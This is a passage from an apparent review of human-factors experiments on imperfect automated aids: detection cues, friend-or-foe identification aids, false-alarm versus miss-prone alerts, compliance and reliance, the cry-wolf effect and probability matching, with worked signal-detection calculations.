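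Warden and colleagues used lookalikes because they expected a machine-vision system to make such mistakes. If they were right, the 2023 result is the better guide to a real aid, even though it comes from 28 students and two trials per cue type with the cue on the wrong object. A cue is harder for an operator to check when the detector has confused a lorry, rather than a rock, with a missile launcher.

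The later experiments did not repeat the finding that the most helpful single cue does the most harm when it is wrong. On the see-through headset and in virtual reality, a line drawn all the way to an object was a better cue than an arrow showing the general direction, but participants made errors at statistically similar rates when either cue was wrong.

### Two cues on the same wrong object

Warden found that people made more errors with two wrong cues than with one. A typical pair combined a general cue, such as a map, with an exact one, such as an outline around the object. Across the 120 participants in the three experiments, the difference was small (*d* = 0.15, *p* = .02), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9 percentage points.

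Both cues in a pair came from the same judgement by the aid and marked the same object, so the second added no evidence about what the object was. Participants may still have treated the cues' agreement as confirmation. The effect reached significance on its own in virtual reality but not on the other two displays.

Pairs of cues still reduced errors overall because most cues were right. Averaged over the reliable and unreliable halves, errors fell from 5.4% to 3.6% on the desktop, from 8.8% to 6.4% on the see-through headset and from 17.5% to 13.2% in virtual reality. The extra cue would be worth using unless a designer considered a wrong selection much worse than other errors.

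*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), a follow-up in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, used the see-through headset to test a different type of cueing mistake. The wrong cues marked spots with no target, while the real target was elsewhere in the scene. The 35 participants made more errors when cues were unreliable, and the increase was about the same for paired cues as for single cues.

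A cue on empty ground gives the participant no lookalike to accept, so the extra errors in that experiment seem to come mostly from searches that started in the wrong place and never reached the target. The paper suggests that the cue may have narrowed attention to the marked spot or that participants may have given it too much weight, and leaves the choice between these explanations to future work. The experiment found no extra harm from pairs of cues, which fits the idea that a second cue does harm by making a wrong object more convincing. However, a difference as small as Warden's would be hard to detect with 35 people.

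### When a mark becomes evidence that someone is hostile

In the experiments so far, the cue was meant to mark the object the participant was looking for. An unlabelled box around a person indicates only where to look, but it can still affect, sometimes rightly, the decision about whether that person is friend or foe.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched an immersive virtual environment for human figures by day and by night. The aid was more likely to mark hostile figures in one condition and friendly figures in another. In a third, it was equally likely to mark either.

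Besides improving detection, the aid increased the soldiers' sensitivity (d′) in telling friend from foe among the figures it cued, perhaps because finding a figure sooner left them more time to study it. The aid's bias instead affected how readily they called a cued figure hostile, shifting their responses in the direction of the bias but by less than it warranted.

To see why it should move at all, suppose a soldier meets 1,000 hostile and 1,000 friendly figures, and the aid marks 90% of the hostile ones and 60% of the friendly ones.

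| | Hostile | Friendly | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| No cue | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Before looking at a uniform or a weapon, the soldier should think a marked figure somewhat more likely to be hostile than friendly. In general,

odds of hostile after a cue = odds before × (share of hostile figures marked ÷ share of friendly figures marked)

Here a cue raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. The absence of a cue is stronger evidence, since it cuts the odds to 0.25. If the aid marked both groups equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a cue would give no information about identity, as with the yellow box in the checkpoint experiment.

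A real detector could easily acquire such a bias. If its developer trained it mostly on images of enemy uniforms and weapons, it might find enemies better than friends, even if the developer didn't intend it as an identification aid. Conversely, soldiers could assume that a "target" detector marks only enemies when it marks everyone. The cue would then unjustifiably make them more willing to call a figure hostile.

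### Sluggish beta

Signal detection theory expresses this readiness as beta (β), the strength of visual evidence a person requires before answering "hostile". With a β of 2, a soldier calls a figure hostile only if its appearance is at least twice as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value is

β = number of friendly figures ÷ number of hostile figures

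In the example, the best β is 1 without the aid, 0.67 for marked figures and 4 for unmarked ones. "Sluggish beta" is a shift toward the best value that stops short of it. A soldier who lowered β from 1 to 0.82 for marked figures would have made half the warranted shift on a logarithmic scale.

The table applies three settings to the 1,500 marked figures, for a soldier whose own ability to tell friend from foe is modest (d′ = 1).

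| β for marked figures | Hostile figures called friendly (of 900) | Friendly figures called hostile (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 278 | 185 |
| 0.82 (half the shift) | 217 | 230 |
| 0.67 (full shift) | 164 | 277 |

The full shift reduces total errors from 463 to about 440, and half the shift gives three quarters of that reduction, so a soldier who shifts only halfway loses little accuracy. But the full shift also makes the soldier call 92 more friendly figures hostile, which far outweighs the reduction in total errors if the soldier then shoots.

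The formula for the best β assumed that both mistakes were equally bad. If calling a friend hostile is one and a half times as bad as calling an enemy friendly, the best β for marked figures is exactly 1, and the soldier should ignore the cue when judging identity. A soldier may therefore shift less than the aid's bias implies either because they fail to use the information or because they consider shooting a friend the worse mistake, and the size of the shift doesn't show which.

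The soldier study suggests telling operators about a known bias. That would help soldiers who had wrongly assumed that marks mean enemies, and also those who had never considered what the marks imply.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this kind of disclosure in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their aid imitated a device that signals a person's transponder. A working transponder identifies its wearer as a friend. If no reply comes back, the device reports "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

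The danger is that operators will read "unknown" as "hostile". How often that reading is correct depends on the base rate, just as a cue's PPV does. Suppose 10% of friendly transponders fail and there are no civilians. Among 100 enemies and 100 friends, the device would label 110 people unknown, and 91% of them would be hostile. Among 100 enemies and 1,000 friends, it would label 200 people unknown, and only half would be hostile.

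Twenty-four participants identified simulated figures with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The experimenters told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much a participant's readiness to call a figure hostile changed between conditions. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance to it more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

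Knowing the aid's reliability may not be enough, however. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate significantly with reliance. This pattern is compatible with the hypothesis Wang, Jamieson and Hollands were testing, that trust links belief to reliance. But with 24 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate direct link.

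The recommendation to tell users how reliable the aid is has better support than the account of trust. For a soldier, the useful figure is the share of "unknown" reports that turn out to be hostile in the current area, and the transponder example shows how quickly that share can change when a unit moves. Even an accurate figure is an average over many people, so it can't identify a particular friend whose transponder is dead. This is one reason designers have also tried displaying the aid's uncertainty about each case.

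## Aids that give false alarms compared with aids that miss targets

A designer who can't make a detector more accurate can still choose its threshold, which determines whether its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly missed targets. Both errors lower the aid's measured reliability equally, but people react to them differently.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance from reliance, as he first did in 2001. Compliance is acting as the aid advises when it gives an alert. For example, a gunner who immediately turns the turret towards every cue shows high compliance. Reliance is trusting that no target is present when the aid is silent. It is high in a gunner who looks away from the terrain to steer a robot and looks back only when a cue arrives.

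### The independence claim

Suppose an operator has only the aid to go on. After a cue, the chance that a target is present equals the PPV, so acting is worthwhile if

PPV × cost of ignoring a real target > (1 − PPV) × cost of acting on nothing

During silence, the chance that a target is present is 1 − NPV. If checking the scene would reveal the target, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − NPV) × cost of overlooking a target > cost of checking

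Because the first rule doesn't contain the NPV and the second doesn't contain the PPV, an operator who followed both would respond to false alarms only by complying less and to misses only by relying less. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) presents this independence claim as an account of how people should respond, which leaves open how they actually respond.

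An aid that never misses provides the clearest test. Its NPV is 100% however many false alarms it gives, so operators can always safely assume that no target is present when it gives no alarm.

### A gauge that was hard to read

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested such an aid in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge lower on the screen. Every 30 seconds the display gave a new safe value and a new tolerance, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The students had to work out whether the needle had left that range and press a key if it had. The experimenters made the gauge awkward on purpose and told the students to give both tasks equal priority.

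Each student completed 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure. One group of eight had no aid. In the other three groups, a synthetic voice spoke whenever the aid detected a failure.

| | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Reliability | 100% | 60% | 60% |
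| PPV | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| NPV | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and a green or red flash after each trial showed whether they had answered correctly.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 0.88 s | 1.91 s |
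| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than those with the miss-prone aid or no aid. The miss-prone group did not differ significantly from the unaided group in speed or accuracy. The analysis excludes one student in the miss-prone group who tracked unusually badly. A d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 93% correct answers if the student makes both kinds of error equally often. A 60% reliable aid could therefore do little for these students except help them respond faster and let them look away from the gauge.

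The response times fit half of the independence claim. False alarms greatly lowered compliance, but misses did not lower it, since students answered a true alert from the miss-prone aid as quickly as one from the perfect aid.

With the false-alarm-prone aid, students reported a failure after 93% of true alerts, but also after 35% of false ones. At these rates, the average student missed about 3 of the 40 failures and reported about 12 that hadn't happened. With the miss-prone aid, the figures were about 2 and 7. The false-alarm-prone group's low d′ thus came mainly from believing false alarms rather than ignoring true ones. Unaided students with balanced errors would have reported a failure on only about 7% of the trials with false alerts, so the voice still influenced students after they had learned to doubt it, although Dixon and colleagues treat the 35% as a sign of low compliance.

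### Tracking while the aid was silent

The experimenters measured reliance, the other half of the claim, through the joystick task. They scored tracking only in the first 5 to 12 seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid knew that it wouldn't miss a failure, so they didn't need to watch the gauge until they heard the voice alert. If false alarms lowered only compliance, these students should have tracked as well as those with the perfect aid.

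The false-alarm-prone group's average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The gap between the false-alarm-prone and perfect aids remained when the experimenters looked only at trials with no failure and no alert (*t*(14) = 3.78, *p* < .01). The difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant. So false alarms impaired the concurrent task at least about as much as misses did, although the independence claim predicts that false alarms do not impair it when the aid is silent.

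(The 2006 report prints an error of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, while its text describes the perfect aid as the better of the two. A higher error means worse tracking, so the two figures have probably changed places. Both are well below the figures for the imperfect aids.)

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Frequent spoken alerts may themselves be disruptive. But each alert came after the scored period, so it could have affected tracking only if its effect carried over to the next trial or if operators anticipated it. False alarms may also be more noticeable than misses, and so damage trust in the aid as a whole.

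A third possibility is that students checked the gauge early to prepare for the alert. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because students who had prepared should have answered faster, and these students were slower. But they could have prepared and still taken longer than students whose aid needed no checking. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, and students had to know the new safe range to judge nearly every alert, so working out the range beforehand would have been sensible even for someone who trusted the silence completely. The tracking result shows that false alarms drew attention to the gauge during silence, but not that students thought the silence unsafe.

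Wiczorek and colleagues removed the concurrent task and the opportunity to prepare. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether each contained a 3, which stood for a threat in a baggage scan. Two seconds before each image, a red or green signal showed whether the aid had detected a threat. Half the images contained the threat, and students gained or lost ten points for each answer. They also did blocks of trials without the aid as a baseline.

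The measure was *c*, the student's reluctance to answer "threat":

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

compliance = *c* unaided − *c* after a red signal

reliance = *c* after a green signal − *c* unaided

A score of zero means that the signal did not change the student's readiness to answer "threat". Two groups had aids with a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%, and their compliance was about the same. The other two groups had aids with an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. Their reliance differed significantly (*p* = .004), and students whose aid had the lower PPV showed no reliance, though nine in ten of its green signals were correct.

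This is better evidence that false alarms weaken trust in an aid's silence, since there was no gauge to preview and no joystick to neglect. It also counts against the idea that false alarms do this because they are more noticeable than misses, since both signals were equally visible and students received feedback after every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid first makes them stop trusting "all clear". *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports the same one-sided pattern in behaviour, but no significant effect of the irrelevant value on people's subjective estimates. People may therefore have changed their behaviour without changing their beliefs about the aid.

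### Operators of unmanned aircraft

The gauge experiment grew out of simulations in which pilots flew an unmanned aircraft, searched the ground for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. In a 2006 study by Dixon and Wickens, an aid sounded an alert when one of four gauges appeared to show a fault. Pilots could check the gauges' green and red zones at a glance. According to Dixon and colleagues, more misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. However, the study's measure of the concurrent task was too coarse to be conclusive.

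Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Thirty-nine student pilots volunteered, but the degrees of freedom in most of the statistical tests imply that the analysis covered about thirty. The pilots flew to a series of places, answered questions about what they saw there and looked for small camouflaged targets on the way. Ten system failures occurred during the flights, some in quiet periods and some while the pilot was inspecting a target.

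In quiet periods, pilots in all four groups detected every failure. The type of error mattered only under high workload.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 14.8 s | 23.3 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 4.0 s | 16 s |
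| Share of looking time on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 19% | 11% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 61% | 75% |

Pilots looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alert from the perfect or miss-prone aid, but took 16 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid. They then spent roughly another seven seconds checking before they responded. (The unaided pilots' first look, at 19 seconds, comes later than their average response, so those two averages can't cover the same set of failures.)

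The miss-prone aid drew attention away from the ground. Pilots who used it watched the gauges more than unaided pilots did, yet detected fewer failures under high workload. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets, although the difference across the four groups was marginal (*p* = .10). Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid watched the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did, so the aid did not reduce the time they spent looking at them, even though it announced nearly every failure.

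The two aids differed less than their names suggest. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. If each aid caught the remaining failures, their PPVs were 75% and 88%. The 60% reliability that Wickens and colleagues quote counts four errors against ten failures and ignores the times an aid was correctly silent. Three false alarms over nine flights seem too few to explain a 12-second delay in looking, but the experimenters had also told the pilots which error to expect, and that warning may have slowed them as much as experience did.

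In those studies the aid monitored gauges. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), the aid detected military targets, which was a much harder task for the operator. In this task, an aid that was only 60% reliable improved performance. Compliance and reliance explained part of the effect of moving the aid's threshold. Telling operators to prioritize the aided task made the combined performance of person and aid worse when the aid was prone to false alarms. Dixon and colleagues say that false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did, as in the gauge studies.

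### A gunner with a robot to control

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, compared the two kinds of aid in a simulated armoured vehicle. Twenty-four students each acted as the gunner, turning a sensor through 360 degrees to find and engage ten enemy soldiers along a 15-minute route. They also had to report ten civilians, whom the aid never cued. Their other tasks were to answer questions over a simulated radio link and to look for targets using a ground robot. In some runs the robot drove itself while they watched its video, in others it drove itself while they also examined its still images, and in the rest they had to steer it.

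The aid indicated a target's direction by showing a dot beside a small diagram of the vehicle and simultaneously buzzing one of eight vibrating units around the gunner's waist. For twelve students, the aid cued all ten enemies in each run and gave eight false alarms. For the other twelve, it cued two enemies, missed eight and gave no false alarms.

These proportions match those of the gauge experiment, with a PPV of 56% for the false-alarm-prone aid and an NPV of 56% for the miss-prone one. However, the average results were in the opposite direction. Gunners found 66% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one, although Chen and Terrence do not report a significant overall difference between the aids.

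The gunners' self-rated attentional control, the ability to concentrate and switch between tasks, affected how the two kinds of aid compared. Chen and Terrence measured it with a 21-item questionnaire and divided the students into lower and higher groups. The table shows the detection rates from their appendix, averaged over the three robot tasks.

| Attentional control | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
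|---|---|---|
| Lower | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| Higher | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Chen and Terrence conclude that misses did more harm to the lower group and false alarms did more harm to the higher group. This interaction was significant (*F*(1, 16) = 7.36). They suggest that the lower group, who found it hard to juggle tasks, relied on the aid, while the higher group trusted their own ability. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid.

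The evidence is stronger for the lower group than for the higher one, whose averages with the two aids differ by only two points. If the students are also split by spatial ability and each subgroup counts equally, the higher group averages 53% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 70% with the miss-prone one. But one of the subgroups behind the 70% is a single gunner, who found 83% of the enemies.

Results on the other tasks also suggest that the group with higher attentional control did better with the miss-prone aid. On the robot task, the interaction between aid and attentional control was significant. For the civilians, Chen and Terrence report a *p* below .05, but their statistic (*F*(1, 16) = 3.60) gives a *p* of about .08. Attentional control may well explain why experiments disagree, but a sample of 24 is too small to establish this.

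The gunners reported 36% of the civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49% with the miss-prone aid. With the miss-prone aid, they had to search for enemies themselves and may have seen more civilians as a result, much as unaided searchers in earlier experiments looked at more of the scene. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't show whether either aid was better than none.

### The case for accepting more false alarms

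Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) write in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that earlier comparisons of alerting systems showed false alarms to cause more problems than misses. Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite in two experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. Student pilots tracked a moving cursor to simulate flying and clicked on any aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course.

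In the first experiment, twelve pilots used an alert that gave as many false alarms as misses. In the second, twelve other pilots used an alert with a lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for each miss. Wickens and Colcombe call the first alert "miss-prone", though only by comparison with the second.

| | Equal errors | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
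| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| PPV | 78% | 72% |
| NPV | 71% | 82% |
| Pilots' d′ | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

(The error counts are for the simple on-off alert. Pilots also used a version with an intermediate "maybe" level, and the last two rows combine both.)

With the lower threshold, pilots detected conflicts far more accurately and tracked slightly better. They took about a second longer to respond, but only when tracking was easy or when the alert had the intermediate level. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that misses are harmful and that the 4:1 ratio was worth its false alarms.

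The difference in accuracy is too large for the alert to explain. The alert's own d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54. If a person and an aid have independent evidence and combine it perfectly, their joint d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squares. Even if the first group had ignored its alert and reached 1.89 alone, equally able pilots with the second alert could have reached at most

√(1.89² + 1.54²) = 2.44

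The second group reached 3.38. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that waiting longer gave these pilots a clearer view of where each aircraft was going, but they say the gain is partly unexplained. The two groups may also have differed in skill, because the experimenters didn't assign pilots to the two thresholds within one experiment.

The improvement in tracking is also doubtful. Colcombe's (2006) doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, describes four experiments with the same kind of traffic display. According to its abstract, higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and worse performance on a memory task. The journal article, published a year later, reports the opposite result for tracking, so it is weak evidence that extra false alarms protect the concurrent task.

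The traffic study shows that a 4:1 ratio can be mild. Because conflicts were common, the lower threshold reduced the PPV by only 6 points and raised the NPV by 11. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, the false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56%, so nearly half its alerts were wrong.

### Why a missed target costs more than a missed gauge reading

The PPV can't explain the contrast between the gauge and gunnery experiments, because the aids in both had the same proportions of errors. The tasks differed in how hard it was to recover from a miss. Students who suspected a missed fault knew where to look, and the needle stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds. They caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. Gunners had to search the full circle around a moving vehicle. Assuming they found both cued enemies in each run, they found only about 43% of the eight uncued ones.

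An operator can check a cue by looking at one place, but when there is no cue, they have to search the whole scene to check for a missed target. With the invented values used earlier for the search model, rejecting one marked object takes 0.25 seconds. Searching a scene of 48 objects and no target takes 13 seconds, which is as long as rejecting 52 false cues. With a gauge, the operator makes both checks by reading the same dial, so experiments with gauges probably underestimate how much harm misses do to someone searching terrain.

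Checking a false cue takes longer when the marked object closely resembles a target, which makes each false alarm more costly.

The comparison also depends on how demanding the concurrent task is. Pilots of the unmanned aircraft detected every failure in quiet periods, whichever errors their aid made. When the gunners had to steer the robot, they found 77% of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 64% with the miss-prone one. When the robot drove itself and sent still images, they found 64% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 74% with the miss-prone one. Chen and Terrence take this to mean that misses hurt the concurrent task only when it is very demanding.

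Alerts also interrupt the operator's other tasks. In the traffic study, spoken alerts made tracking slightly worse than visual ones did when the threshold was low, but not when it was high, and the difference at the low threshold was only marginal. A buzz or a voice for each cue could therefore make false alarms more harmful than silent boxes on a screen would. This may partly explain why the voice in the gauge experiment did so much harm.

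Most of the experiments give little weight to how the consequences of a false alarm and a miss differ. Wiczorek and colleagues deducted ten points for either error, and d′ doesn't reflect how serious either error is.

A target or fault was present in about half the cases in the gauge, gunner, traffic and digit experiments. This lets experimenters fairly compare an aid that has a PPV of 56% with another that has an NPV of 56%. Such a pair can't exist when targets are rare. If 2% of locations contain targets, an aid that never cues anything has an NPV of 98%, and any aid that does better than chance has a higher NPV, though its PPV can still be 5% or less. Operators in the field will therefore see many more false alarms than misses from almost any aid with a useful hit rate, and they may not learn of the misses until much later.

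### Where designers set the threshold

Designers of warning systems usually choose a low threshold because they regard a miss as a worse error than a false alarm. As a result, their systems produce many more false alarms than misses. Colcombe explains that the threshold should be high when an event is rare, because nearly everything that triggers the aid will be harmless, but low when the event is catastrophic.

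Both enter the formula for the best β, used earlier for a soldier telling friend from foe and here applied to the aid:

β = (non-targets ÷ targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the scene with 20 targets in 1,000 locations, the first ratio is 49. The middle threshold described earlier, with 18 hits and 98 false alarms, corresponds to a β of 1, so it is the best choice if one miss is as harmful as 49 false alarms. If a miss is only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best β is 4.9, and the designer should set a stricter threshold, which leaves more targets unmarked.

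The formula uses a fixed value for the harm each error does, but the experiments show that this harm depends on the operator. A false alarm takes time to check, and it does further harm if it slows the operator's response to the next true alert or leads them to watch a scene that the aid has correctly left unmarked. An uncued target does less harm if the operator has the time and skill to find it unaided. A designer would need to estimate these effects for the specific task, and the best threshold for a busy gunner may differ from the best one for an analyst with no other task.

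Some aids could wait longer before alerting the operator instead of moving the threshold. Colcombe notes that a collision warning becomes more accurate as the aircraft get closer, but a later warning leaves the pilot less time to turn away. Similarly, a drone could fly closer before reporting an object, if the extra time and exposure were acceptable.

Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low threshold but warn against extending their result to extreme settings. About 70% of the warnings from their second alert were true. Where dangerous events are very rare, that share can fall well below half, and Wickens and Colcombe expect the small delays in their experiment could then become much larger.

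## The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, operators may respond more slowly or less often, even to true alerts. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Schuler traces the term to the psychologist Breznitz, who wrote about false alarms in 1984.

The cry-wolf effect is defined by how operators respond to true alerts. An operator who dismisses false alerts and answers true ones is doing the job well, even if most alerts get no response. To detect the effect, experimenters therefore have to score responses to true alerts separately.

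### Ignoring, delaying and checking

An operator who ignores a cue on a real tank misses the tank, unless they happen to find it unaided. An operator who responds late usually still finds it, though it may have moved or fired by then. Checking the cue before responding also slows the operator down, but it provides evidence about whether the cue is right.

People may respond slowly to an alert because they are reluctant to act on it or because they are checking it, and response times alone can't show which. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly to warnings with a low PPV, which fits either explanation. In the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, the false-alarm-prone group responded slowly to true alerts but still reported nearly all the failures that those alerts signaled.

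Even a few false alarms can delay responses to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings to move over for an approaching emergency vehicle. By the third event, drivers whose earlier warnings had all been true moved over sooner than those who had received a false one. Two false alarms slowed drivers no more than one did. Drivers who received warnings still moved over sooner than drivers who received none. The experiment included only three events, so it can't show the effect of hundreds of false alarms.

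### When ignoring an alert is a mistake

Suppose an operator can only respond to an alert or ignore it. Let *C_M* be the cost of a missed target and *C_F* the cost of a needless response. The earlier rule for acting on a cue then rearranges to

PPV > *C_F* ÷ (*C_F* + *C_M*)

If missing a target is 20 times as bad as looking needlessly, looking is worthwhile when the PPV is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, striking on the alert alone is justified only when the PPV is above 20 ÷ 21, or 95%. The aid in the earlier worked example has a PPV of 15.5%, so a gunner who looks at every box but does not strike on the alert alone is using it properly.

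Most operators can check before they act. Schuler presents a rule for this case, which he credits to Yang (2024). It assumes that checking always reveals the truth. If a check costs *k*, and *C_F* is now the cost of acting wrongly without one, checking is the best choice when

*k* ÷ *C_M* < PPV < 1 − *k* ÷ *C_F*

Suppose a look costs 1 unit, a missed target 20 and a wrongful strike 400. The operator should ignore alerts if the PPV is below 5%, look if it is between 5% and 99.75%, and strike without looking only if it is higher still. The option of a cheap look thus raises the PPV needed for an unchecked strike from 95% to 99.75%. (The lower limit is 5% instead of 4.8% because this version also charges for looks at real targets.)

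When an operator is busy, inspecting one cue leaves less time for the others. If ten cues arrive and a gunner has time to inspect only three, the gunner must ignore seven. The best option is to ignore the least promising ones, which is easier if the aid gives graded alerts.

### Matching responses to the share of true alerts

Under the cost rule, a person who has no information besides the alert should respond to every alert if the PPV is above the threshold and to none if it is below. In a well-known experiment, most people responded to some alerts but not others.

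Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task that required coordinated movements. The alarms had different colours and cockpit sounds, and 25%, 50% or 75% of them were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, a student whose alarms were 25% true responded to about a quarter of them. About 10% of the students responded in an all-or-none way. According to Schuler, these students ignored alarms that were 25% true and responded to alarms that were 75% true.

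To see why matching is a poor policy, suppose a person responds to a share *r* of alerts, chosen without regard to which are true. The expected cost per alert is

*r*(1 − PPV)*C_F* + (1 − *r*)PPV × *C_M*

This is a straight line in *r*, so the penalty is always lowest when *r* is 0 or 1. The table shows the total penalty for 100 alerts when a missed target adds 20 and a needless look adds 1.

| Policy | 25% true | 50% true | 75% true |
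|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alert | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Match the share of true alerts | 394 | 525 | 394 |
| Ignore every alert | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

At a PPV of 25%, an operator who matches their response rate to the PPV responds to only about 6 of the 25 true alerts in every 100. Matching is worse than the better all-or-none policy even when ignoring a true alert and responding to a false one are equally bad. Responding to every alert at a PPV of 75%, or to none at 25%, is correct for 75% of alerts, while matching is correct for 62.5%.

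An operator can have a response rate equal to the PPV without making this mistake. Someone who checks every alert and responds only to the true ones will have that same rate and make no errors. So a matching response rate shows poor judgement only if the operator had no way to tell which alerts were true.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people kept matching for real money even when the sequence had no pattern they could identify or exploit, so thinking they have spotted a pattern may not fully explain why people match. Many of them rated the all-or-none policy as better once the researchers described it. This suggests that operators could learn the policy fairly easily, although the participants were not responding to alarms.

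### When people can check

Schuler describes four experiments, published by Manzey and colleagues in 2014, in which volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm system whose PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. When they couldn't check the alarms, they ignored many of them at low PPVs. Most followed an all-or-none policy, meaning they gave the same response at least 90% of the time, and only people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less ignored nearly all of them. This contrasts with Bliss and colleagues' result, so matching can't be universal.

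When the volunteers could check the alarms, they ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more work. But when the other task became harder, the volunteers began to ignore alarms again. This result matters for a gunner or a pilot, who may have a way to check a cue but no time to do it.

Schuler's own experiment tracked how such behaviour develops. In a simulated drone mission, 125 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid indicated whether a threat was present. To check the aid, they had to switch to another display that showed four images. Each student did 100 ten-second trials with one of five aids. The aids had the same sensitivity and threshold, but threats were more common in some groups than in others, so the aids' PPVs differed. Nobody told the students their aid's PPV.

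| PPV | Alerts ignored unchecked, first quarter | Alerts ignored unchecked, last quarter | Alerts checked, last quarter | Alerts followed unchecked, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 36% | 59% | 6% |
| 33% | 5% | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| 46% | 0% | 5% | 65% | 29% |
| 57% | 5% | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 67% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 54% |

Students with the two worst aids learned to ignore about a third of the alerts, presumably true and false ones alike, since they hadn't checked them. But they checked more than half, making checking the most common response to a poor aid. An experiment that recorded only whether students followed alerts blindly would not have shown this.

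The scoring made ignoring alerts a good policy in this experiment. A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points, but Schuler calculates that each look at the images lost a student 3.97 points on the joystick task, so checking was never worthwhile. The best policy was to follow every alert if the PPV was above 50% and ignore them all if it was below. The students with the worst aids therefore moved closer to the best policy as they ignored more alerts. The same habit would be a serious mistake in a setting where missing one target loses as much as looking 20 times.

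The figure of 3.97 comes from comparing trials on which students chose to check with trials on which they chose not to, and these may have differed in other ways. The conclusion is still fairly safe, because checking would not be worthwhile at any PPV unless each look lost students less than 2.5 points.

### Compliance and checking across 22 studies

Schuler also statistically combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. He and a colleague screened 20,485 records published between 1996 and mid-2021 and kept 22 studies, all of which used an imperfect aid and a dual-task design.

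| Behaviour | Predictor | Slope | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with an alert without checking | PPV | 0.74 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking an alert | PPV | −0.52 | 3 | 21 |
| Relying on silence without checking | NPV | 0.89 | 9 | 82 |
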